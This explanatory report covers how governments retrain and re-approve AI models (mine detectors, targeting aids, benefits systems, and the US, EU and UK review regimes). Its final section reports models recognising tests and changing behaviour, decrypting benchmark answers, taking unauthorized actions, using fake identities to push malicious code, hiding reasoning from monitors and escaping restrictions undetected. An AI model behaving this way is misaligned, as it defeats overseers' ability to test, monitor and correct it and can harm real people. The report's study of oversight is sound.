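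The last safeguard is rollback, a return to the old version. The agency has to keep the old weights, instructions and settings together, decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, and practice doing it. With a hosted model, rollback works only while the vendor still offers the old version. Rollback also doesn't undo decisions the new version has already made, so the agency has to record which version made each benefits decision to be able to find the families whose claims it should reopen.

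### Project AMMO

The Navy's mine-hunting project shows how much faster retraining can become. Verdict reports that the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit began working together in 2022 because detectors were inaccurate and slow to adapt. The unit chose five companies, including Domino Data Lab and Arize AI, to supply tools for tracking, changing and reinstalling the models.

Doug Beck, then the unit's director, described the old process in April 2024. Operators of the Lionfish, an underwater drone, had to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the new tools cut this to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australian forces. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives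 the Navy's figure of a 97 percent reduction, from an exercise in the fall of 2023. This is consistent with Taylor's account, since going from six months to six days is a reduction of about 97 percent.

Some of the time saved presumably came from no longer using the mail. The figures measure only speed, not whether the retrained detectors found more mines or still recognized the old ones. gCaptain reported the closest thing to a result, a statement by the unit's Navy lead that the effort had halved the time needed to search the seabed. A six-day update leaves time to run thousands of saved images through the old and new versions, but little time for trials at sea.

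The Navy extended the work beyond mines with a $16.5 million award in April 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The Navy contract Stone reported a year later is worth up to six times as much.

### A pipeline that saved three minutes

*Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system at the drone maker General Atomics. It retrains a model that recognizes objects at sea from an aircraft. Analysts select and label useful clips from the aircraft's recordings. Software then trains several candidate models, records how it made each one and stores the best in a central register. The model's mistakes on later flights go into the training data.

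Chen and colleagues report that automation cut the time to run the pipeline by 75 percent, from 222.3 seconds to 54.0, a saving of less than three minutes. These figures cover only an operator's typing, clicking and routine steps, which they estimated from standard times for each action. They left out labeling, deciding what to try and waiting for the computer to train the model, which they expected to take equally long with or without automation.

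Accuracy also rose by about 10.6 percent after the pipeline came into use, but the training data grew by about 11 percent over the same period. Without a model trained by hand on the same data for comparison, nobody can tell how much the pipeline contributed. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the team couldn't have kept up with the new data without it.

The better argument for the pipeline is its record-keeping. It saves more than 40 measurements and settings for each model in one place, compared with 15 before. Under the manual process, developers stored results in their own folders and didn't consistently track which weights they had released. An agency in that position would struggle to roll back an update because it might not know which version to restore.

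### Update opacity

Even a well-tested update can leave users unsure what has changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version answers an input differently from the previous one.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that unexplained updates undermine the trust people build through experience with a model. A clinician learns over months when to believe a model's warnings, and an update can make those lessons wrong without any sign on the screen. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. In other cases the record is buried in technical documents or is too detailed to use during an emergency.

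Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for announcing changes. The agency or vendor would tell a group of users about a change only if it was large enough to affect how that group should rely on the system, so a clinician and an auditor might receive different notices about the same update. They propose this because users would soon stop reading the notices if every change were announced, and stopping all updates would leave the model to drift.

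Users usually don't know why a model gives its answers, but they learn from experience where it fails. After an update, they can no longer rely on that knowledge. Most of them need to know what changed more than why. "The new version makes more mistakes on typed forms" would help a caseworker more than an explanation of the training method. The agency can write that sentence from its own regression test results, but a vendor that has never seen the agency's forms can't.

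A weakness of thresholds is that someone has to judge a change's importance before seeing its effects. OpenAI, for example, didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Copies of the same system can also differ from place to place. If nine Army brigades each retrained their own detector, a sergeant who moved between brigades would find the same screen and product name, but a model that missed different vehicles.

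## When must a changed model be tested and approved again?

An agency that has run staged tests on an update may still need someone else's permission to use it. In the United States, up to four official reviews may apply to a government model, depending on where it runs and how people use its answers.

| Review | What it examines | Who decides | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Security of an information system | A senior agency official | A change likely to affect security, or an expiry date |
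| Operational testing | Whether a military system works in realistic conditions | Military testers, with the Pentagon's test office overseeing larger programs | A change that officials consider large enough |
| Autonomous-weapons directive | Weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves | Three senior defense officials | A substantial difference from what they approved |
| White House rules for high-impact AI | Civil uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety | The agency that uses the AI | The agency's own schedule for reassessment |

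### Authorization to operate

Before an information system goes onto a federal network, its owner documents its security controls, such as encryption, access rules and activity logs. An assessor tests the controls and reports any weaknesses. The authorizing official, a senior manager who answers for the risk, then decides whether to accept the risk that remains. The authorization may last for a fixed term, traditionally up to three years, or continue as long as the agency monitors the system properly.

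The same official decides whether a later change calls for a new authorization. In its 2018 guide to the process, NIST, the US standards agency, describes a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Examples include a new operating system or application, different network ports and new types of information.

Retraining often changes only a model's weights. Their format, the server they run on and the kinds of image users send can all stay the same. An official worried about poisoned training data could reasonably treat the new weights as a significant change, while another might treat them as routine. Either way, the assessor would be looking at security, and a mine detector that misses twice as many mines as before can still pass every check of its passwords and encryption.

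For cloud services, agencies rely on FedRAMP, a government-wide security program. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a system that lets providers make most of their significant changes without waiting for approval, though they must report them. A provider that adds a model to an already approved AI service can report it up to ten business days later, as long as no new service receives the customers' data. An agency may therefore learn of a new model after its staff have started using it.

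The Department of Defense also offers a continuous authorization. An official approves a team's methods for building, testing and monitoring software, and the team can then release new versions without getting approval for each one. This suits models that are retrained often, as long as the approved methods include tests of how well the model does its job.

### Operational testing

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions, often against a mock enemy. By law, a major weapon program can't go into full production until it completes its initial operational test. The military services' test agencies run the tests. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans for the programs it oversees and reports the results to Congress.

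The department's 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems adds requirements for models. One, quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), is that the government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could do well in testing because it had already seen the images.

After the initial test, the services can run follow-on tests of later versions. Program offices and testers must decide which changes warrant one, because no rule sets how much a model's weights or error rate must change before a new test is required. Some AI tools have no initial operational test, either because they are too small for the test office to oversee or because, like the chatbots, they fall outside the manual.

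### Autonomous weapons

The strictest rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

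Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. It doesn't apply when a human chooses the targets, or when a supervised system defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review for an urgent military need. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a working group advises military leaders on whether a weapon needs the review.

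A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes, for example to its algorithms or operating environment, take it outside the earlier approval. The wording of that approval therefore matters. If officials approved a drone to attack "armored vehicles in desert terrain", moving it to a forest should reopen the review. If they approved it to attack "armored vehicles" without specifying terrain, the program office could argue that nothing important has changed.

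The directive also has a broader testing rule that includes semi-autonomous weapons. The military departments must test any changes made after the initial operational test and watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests. This rule is the clearest requirement to retest a retrained model in any of the four reviews, although it lets the testers decide how large the test should be.

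The tests have to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the previous version of the directive said "ensure", which is a stronger requirement. The newer wording is more realistic for machine learning, since no set of tests can guarantee how a model will behave on every input. However, officials must now decide how much confidence is enough.

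*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that people also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. A drone might follow a vehicle that an operator picked, lose it behind a building and then lock on to a similar one. If the drone, rather than the operator, is judged to have selected the second vehicle, three senior officials could have to review the weapon.

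### High-impact civil uses

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on using AI, M-25-21, covers civil uses that it calls high-impact. A use is high-impact when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. A model that decides who gets disability benefits would qualify. National security systems are exempt.

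An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. It had until April 2026 to apply these practices to existing systems or stop using those systems, although its chief AI officer can grant waivers. The agency does all of this itself, and no outside body approves the result.

The impact assessment must include a schedule and procedures for reassessment, but the agency chooses them. The memo that M-25-21 replaced required a human review, with new performance tests, at least once a year and after any significant modification. An agency can still adopt that rule. If it instead reassesses only once a year, it could retrain a benefits model two months after one review and use the new version for ten months before the next formal review.

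### A retraining that all four reviews could miss

Suppose an Army headquarters uses a model to mark suspected rocket launchers in drone video, and an officer decides whether to recommend each one as a target. The software runs on a server and isn't part of any weapon. The Army then retrains the model on video from a new region.

The new version finds 94 percent of launchers, up from 90. But it mistakes 6 percent of civilian trucks carrying pipes for launchers, up from 1 percent. If the videos show 20 launchers and 2,000 such trucks, the old version marks 18 launchers and 20 trucks, so nearly half of its alerts are correct. The new version marks about 19 launchers and 120 trucks, so about one alert in seven is correct.

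The Army could start using this version without reopening any of the four reviews. The authorizing official may see no change in the server's security. If the test office doesn't oversee the tool, nobody outside the Army has to decide whether it needs another operational test. The directive covers only weapons, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems.

The only formal safeguard left would be the department's September 2026 instruction on software, which would require the Army to check the new version against its own benchmarks before deployment. That check would find the problem if the benchmarks included civilian trucks, but the organization that retrained the model could also be the one that chose them.

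The result depends heavily on the tool being advisory. If the same model were part of a drone that selected its own targets, the Army would have to test the change, and the new region might reopen the senior review. Yet an officer with two minutes to check each alert may rely on the model almost as much as the drone would.

### Guidance without triggers

Lugo and Davis applied the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to an imaginary targeting program. The program combines camera, radar and signals data, runs in the field with a poor network connection and recommends targets to a human operator. Their method, policy scenario analysis, is meant to find where the rules give no clear answer before the gap causes trouble in a real program.

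For each of five concerns, the study recorded the circumstances, the plans the program would have to write, the policies that applied and the likely consequences of any gap. The policies came from a list of 20 documents collected in November 2025. Every concern except testing had only partial guidance, including lifecycle management.

The core rules had no clear triggers for detecting drift, or for retraining or re-authorizing a model, and this was the main gap in lifecycle management. Lugo and Davis warn of "procedural flattening", in which a program treats a materially different model as an ordinary software update and skips the tests the model needs.

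Their conventional flight-planning program didn't have this problem. Its weather and airspace data came from known providers on predictable schedules, and new data rarely required anyone to revalidate the program's basic logic.

The guidance also doesn't clearly require a program to record which data, weights, software and settings went into each release. Without those records, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from poisoned data, a software bug or the latest retraining.

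Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI program's support strategy state what will trigger monitoring, retraining, a return to the old version and re-authorization. A program could do this now. Their study can't show how many programs already have good triggers. It also leaves out the 2024 operational test manual for AI. It predates the September 2026 instruction, but that instruction doesn't mention retraining either.

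### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

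A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the scores it must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a lung-scan model to work with a new brand of scanner. The plan couldn't let the manufacturer turn the model into a test for heart disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that fails the planned tests, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

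The FDA was already accepting such plans before the law passed. In February 2020 it authorized Caption Health's heart-ultrasound software along with a plan for future modifications. Most AI devices still have no plan. Outsiders also have a hard time judging how well the plans work, because manufacturers keep the test results for each change in their own records. A published summary can describe the tests a company promised to run without including the results.

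The Navy could write a similar plan for its mine detector. The plan might allow retraining on images from a new seabed if the new version still found enough of the known mines, but require a full review before the detector looked for a new type of mine. It should also approve a return to the old version in advance, so that nobody has to wait for permission to undo a bad update.

The choice of comparison is important. Suppose the approved detector finds a share $P_0$ of mines, and the plan allows each version to be worse than the previous one by up to $\delta$. After $n$ updates, the plan guarantees only that

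$$P_n \geq P_0 - n\delta$$

If the first version finds 95 percent of mines and each update may lose one percentage point, the tenth update could find only 85 percent without breaking the plan. Comparing every version with the original keeps the minimum at 94 percent. The Navy would also need to replace some of its test images as the old ones may no longer resemble the places where the drones work.

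A plan can save a lot of review time. If a unit retrained a detector every month and each version needed a three-month review, a year of updates would require 36 months of review. If a plan cut the review to one week for 11 of the 12 updates and the other still needed three months, the total would be about 24 weeks. The saving depends on most changes being foreseeable, which is more likely for a hospital scanner than for a detector whose targets an enemy is trying to disguise.

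### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service and again after a "substantial modification". The act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

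If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself. The provider can therefore both write the plan and judge whether a change falls within it.

If a customer, such as a welfare office, substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought, the customer becomes the system's provider under the act and takes on the provider's duties. That gives the office a reason to think before fine-tuning a model, though it might also discourage useful repairs.

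The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. There is therefore little evidence of how often retraining counts as a substantial modification.

### Safety cases in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Each defense organization must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The ministry has also long used safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The system's owner must keep the argument up to date.

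A safety case could help evaluators decide more precisely what to retest. If a drone's safety case includes the claim that the drone recognizes people at night, and the evidence is a test of last year's weights, retraining the model removes the support for that claim. The evidence about the drone's brakes still holds, so nobody has to test them again.

The method works only if people take it seriously. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers involved, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. An agency could make the same mistake by assuming that a model is safe because it passed its last ten reviews.

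### Accrediting a model

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, announced a pilot in 2024 to accredit computer-vision models. The agency wanted a standard way to evaluate how developers had built a model and how reliable it was. Other organizations that trusted the accreditation could avoid repeating the same tests, but it would need clear limits, because a model that works on satellite images of ports may fail on images of forests.

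An accreditation should also identify the exact version of the model. An agency can do this with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if even one weight changes. The agency could then program a drone to load only models whose hashes are on the approved list. A hash can't show whether a change matters, and an agency can't calculate one for a hosted model because it doesn't have the file.

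### What Congress has ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to create a standard way to assess AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives the text and its deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up a team under the chief AI officer |
| January 1, 2027 | Name offices to lead on different uses of AI |
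| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team and hand its duties to a successor |

The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and the time periods for validating models. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. It could therefore set the missing rules for when a model must be reassessed, but the law doesn't require reassessment after a model changes. If vendors keep releasing versions about every eight weeks, a system could go through six of them in the year after its assessment.

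The definition of a major system leaves another gap because it requires at least 500 users a year, along with other conditions about the system's importance. A chatbot with hundreds of thousands of users could easily qualify, but the rocket-launcher model would not if only 80 officers used it, even though its mistakes could be far more dangerous.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them intended to speed up adoption. Kraus (2026) warned in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the department might apply the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the text suggests, because department leaders are more willing to take risks for speed.

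### What the House proposed for 2027

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed an AI Model Rapid Deployment Framework. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the framework would aim to put AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. This would give the secretary's 30-day target a basis in law.

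The framework would keep existing testing requirements and create a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. Officials could reuse evidence from earlier authorizations. The chief AI officer would report to Congress every year on progress toward the 30-day objective, and would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system. The text doesn't require the officer to measure how often a new version turns out to be worse. It also leaves out models that serve a single program, such as a mine detector, so it wouldn't speed up their approval.

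Another section would do more for tools like the rocket-launcher model. It would give the department a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and its related policies to cover AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions about using force. The revised policies would have to include periodic reviews and procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" to models, data or operating conditions. The committee's summary calls this "rapid revalidation", but a procedure for fielding a changed model quickly doesn't necessarily require testing it, so much would depend on how the department wrote the policy.

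By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's was still at the committee stage. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The December 8 text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the subcommittee's plan for a list of test facilities and regional test centers. The bill was not yet law on that date, and the department had no statutory duty to meet the 30-day objective or revise the directive.

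### Faster security checks

The Army's Project Gatekeeper is meant to speed up authorization to operate, which often takes months. Vendors can upload software to an isolated copy of the Army's environment and test it against the Army's security standards, even before they bid for a contract. Mitchell reported that the Army's acting chief information officer wants a company to be able to log in, submit its code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. An Army official said the project aimed to make the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements.

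Quick security checks would let a vendor submit every retrained version of a model. But the green check mark would mean only that the software had met security standards. The Army would still need to test a new detector on labeled images to learn whether it found fewer tanks than the old one.

Congress is also pressing for faster authorizations. The fiscal 2026 act requires timelines for officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate's 2027 bill would require security documents that software can read, with a policy due by October 2027, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Software could then find the parts of an authorization that an update affects, so officials would have less to reread.

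### Fewer people to oversee tests

In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The order described some of the office's work as redundant and projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

That order did not cover the military services' test agencies, which run the tests. Their testers can still retest a retrained model, but DOT&E has fewer people to question a decision not to retest. The smaller staff matters most for AI because the rules leave so much to judgment. A program office under pressure to deliver has a reason to call a change minor, and DOT&E is one of the few bodies that can disagree and report directly to Congress.

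Congress has placed some limits on further cuts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department can't eliminate certain teams that attack its systems as part of operational tests without first giving Congress a certification. But Kraus reports that the same act created an alternative test pathway for new software programs to "enhance agility". A shorter test could be better if it focused on what had changed.

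### The case that re-approval is too slow

Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, writes that authorizations in all three services routinely take three to six months or longer. In that time, a vendor that releases a version every 57 days would release one to three more. Officials would be approving versions that were already out of date, so staff would always be using an old model.

Some of the delay comes from repeated work. An Army authorization for software on an office network doesn't automatically cover the same software in the field. Courtney also gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts engine faults. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers wouldn't even have to look at the Air Force's evidence. Courtney recommends certification levels that all the services accept and a standard list of each model's components.

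The three-to-six-month figure should be read with some care, because Courtney gives no data set for it and doesn't separate first authorizations from updates. The Gemini update on GenAI.mil took eight weeks, which is shorter than that range.

Delay can also be dangerous when an enemy adapts quickly. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a memo to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If attackers change their drones' shape or flight pattern every few weeks, a detector that waits six months for approval may be useless by the time it arrives. Meanwhile, troops keep using the old version, which nobody has tested against the new drones either.

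### The case that re-approval is too thin

Critics of the current rules can point to the rocket-launcher example, where a model could become much less reliable without any review being reopened. Most of the months Courtney describes go into security authorization, which provides little evidence of whether a model still works, so a long wait doesn't guarantee thorough testing.

The people who retrain a model often decide whether it needs another review. They know the model best, but they have deadlines and may overestimate their own improvements. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October 2026 for the 2027 defense act to include robust protections for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

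There is little public evidence of harm from a model that skipped re-approval, perhaps because program offices usually make sensible decisions, or because nobody recorded the failures. The case for firmer re-approval triggers is mainly that a serious regression could easily get through, and that some regressions could be caught with little testing. A rule could require every retrained targeting model to pass a fixed set of independently chosen cases, and this testing would take days rather than months.

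Such a rule wouldn't have to slow approval. When the server and its software haven't changed, an authorizing official can reuse the old security evidence and ask only where the new weights came from, so testers could spend the time saved on the trucks.

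## Can repeat tests of advanced models be trusted?

If every new version must pass the same test cases, those cases can become less informative over time. Developers may train on them, the work may change, or models may improve until every version passes. Recent language models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

### How a test wears out

Test questions leak when they or their answers get into the material a model learns from or can look up. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes leaks from BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. Some of the answers had appeared in papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a model could come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

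Leakage can hide a decline. Suppose a share $\ell$ of the cases has leaked and the model gets all of those right. If its accuracy on new cases is $p$, the test will show

$$A = \ell + (1-\ell)\,p$$

If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent and a third of the cases have leaked, the test will still show 90 percent.

High scores on public material are therefore hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software flaws. The model may have remembered some of them from its training data. But a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser, and memory is a less likely explanation for finding new flaws.

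Even images that never leave a classified network can become a less reliable test if developers keep using them to choose between versions. Suppose the Navy has 20 candidate versions of a mine detector, all 90 percent accurate, and tests each on the same 253 images. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 93.5 percent on average, by luck. The Navy would need new images to find out that the winner is only 90 percent accurate.

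A test can also stop resembling the work an agency uses the model for, or never have resembled it closely. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Claude Mythos 5. AISI had switched off the vendor's cyber safeguards and given the model internet access, and it said this setup did not reflect commercial use. An agency that uses the model with its safeguards on can't estimate its own risk from those figures.

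AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring such tests as they run. The changes were necessary, but they make old and new results harder to compare. If the next model takes fewer unauthorized actions, the new controls could be the reason.

Many tests also cover too little of the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers who try to make AI fail concentrate on the model and overlook the people and software around it. A benefits model could answer every test question correctly and still reject eligible families because another program sends it outdated records.

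Finally, scores can approach the maximum. AISI used two simulated networks to test whether models could carry out long cyberattacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Models can still improve on these scores, but once they complete both networks every time, the test can't show which model is more capable.

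Even before that point, a score can understate an improvement. On the published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent, a difference of about eight points, but Mythos 5.2 missed 44 percent fewer flaws.

### When a model recognizes a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. The simplest way to measure it is to read the reasoning that many language models write before answering. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

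A model may also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in writing. For its November 2026 report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal signals. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the signals linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) quotes the method and results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

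A third method is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

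| Measured by | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in a test | Mythos 5.2: 96% |
| Anthropic | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Mythos 5.2: 43%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| peralice | Runs with cheating, before and after adding the line | Fable 5.2: 34% to 7%; Fable 5.1: 57% to 53% |

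### What the figures say about behavior in use

A model can raise the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behavior. The figure also covers only test runs. If the model suspected a test just as often during real office work, that suspicion couldn't explain a difference in behavior between the two.

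Anthropic's 43 percent is more worrying because it counts cases where awareness affected a choice. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds 20 harmful actions, all among the 570 in which awareness played no part. The rate is 2 percent overall but 3.5 percent among those 570, and the second figure may be a better guide to real use. The true rate could be even higher if the scenarios that looked most like tests were also the most tempting.

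The experiment with the added line measured a change in behavior, and it also suggests that a good test result can mislead. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

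A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent created fake identities to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code, which the developer rejected. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agency can't dismiss such attacks as harmless role-play, because a fielded model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could attack them too. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

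XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better in tests of this kind, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, severely harmful actions occurred in roughly 80 percent of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1. The company cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behavior.

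A model could in principle also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. AISI reported in late 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted (CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026).

For these reasons, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the model may be behaving well because of that suspicion.

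### Visible reasoning as evidence

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this oversight work are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

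Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this could also decide a fairly complicated benefits claim without leaving any reasoning for an auditor to read.

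Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when instructed to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in real use. Google also says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored.

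Monitors that see only a model's actions are also missing more. In the least protected of AISI's simulated settings, Mythos 5.2 escaped its restrictions without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

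AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. If a model's written reasoning reveals a plan to falsify a record, that is a good reason to stop the model. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence of good behavior, so an official reviewing a benefits decision should check the stated reasons against the case file.

### Who should run the tests?

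The vendor has the best access because it holds the weights, the training data and the records of earlier tests, and it can look for test awareness that the model doesn't express. But it also has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders often can't repeat its work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some of the headline results depend on internal methods or on settings unavailable through public connections to the model. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

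An independent tester has less of a stake in the result, but the vendor usually decides what the tester can see. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The agreement was unpaid, and METR approved the final summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it first.

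The version an outsider tests may also differ from the one an agency buys. METR's (2026) assessment of Mythos 5.2 was released with the model on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23 and were of an early snapshot.

Governments have more influence than a nonprofit, though not always enough to get access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, Ticong reports, although AISI had previously received models at several stages of development. AISI tested the next version before release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by AISI, says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

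Apollo Research, a safety lab, proposes placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test the company's safety claims directly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) mentions a first pilot with OpenAI. Working inside the company would give evaluators much better access, but they would still need the right to publish results the company disliked.

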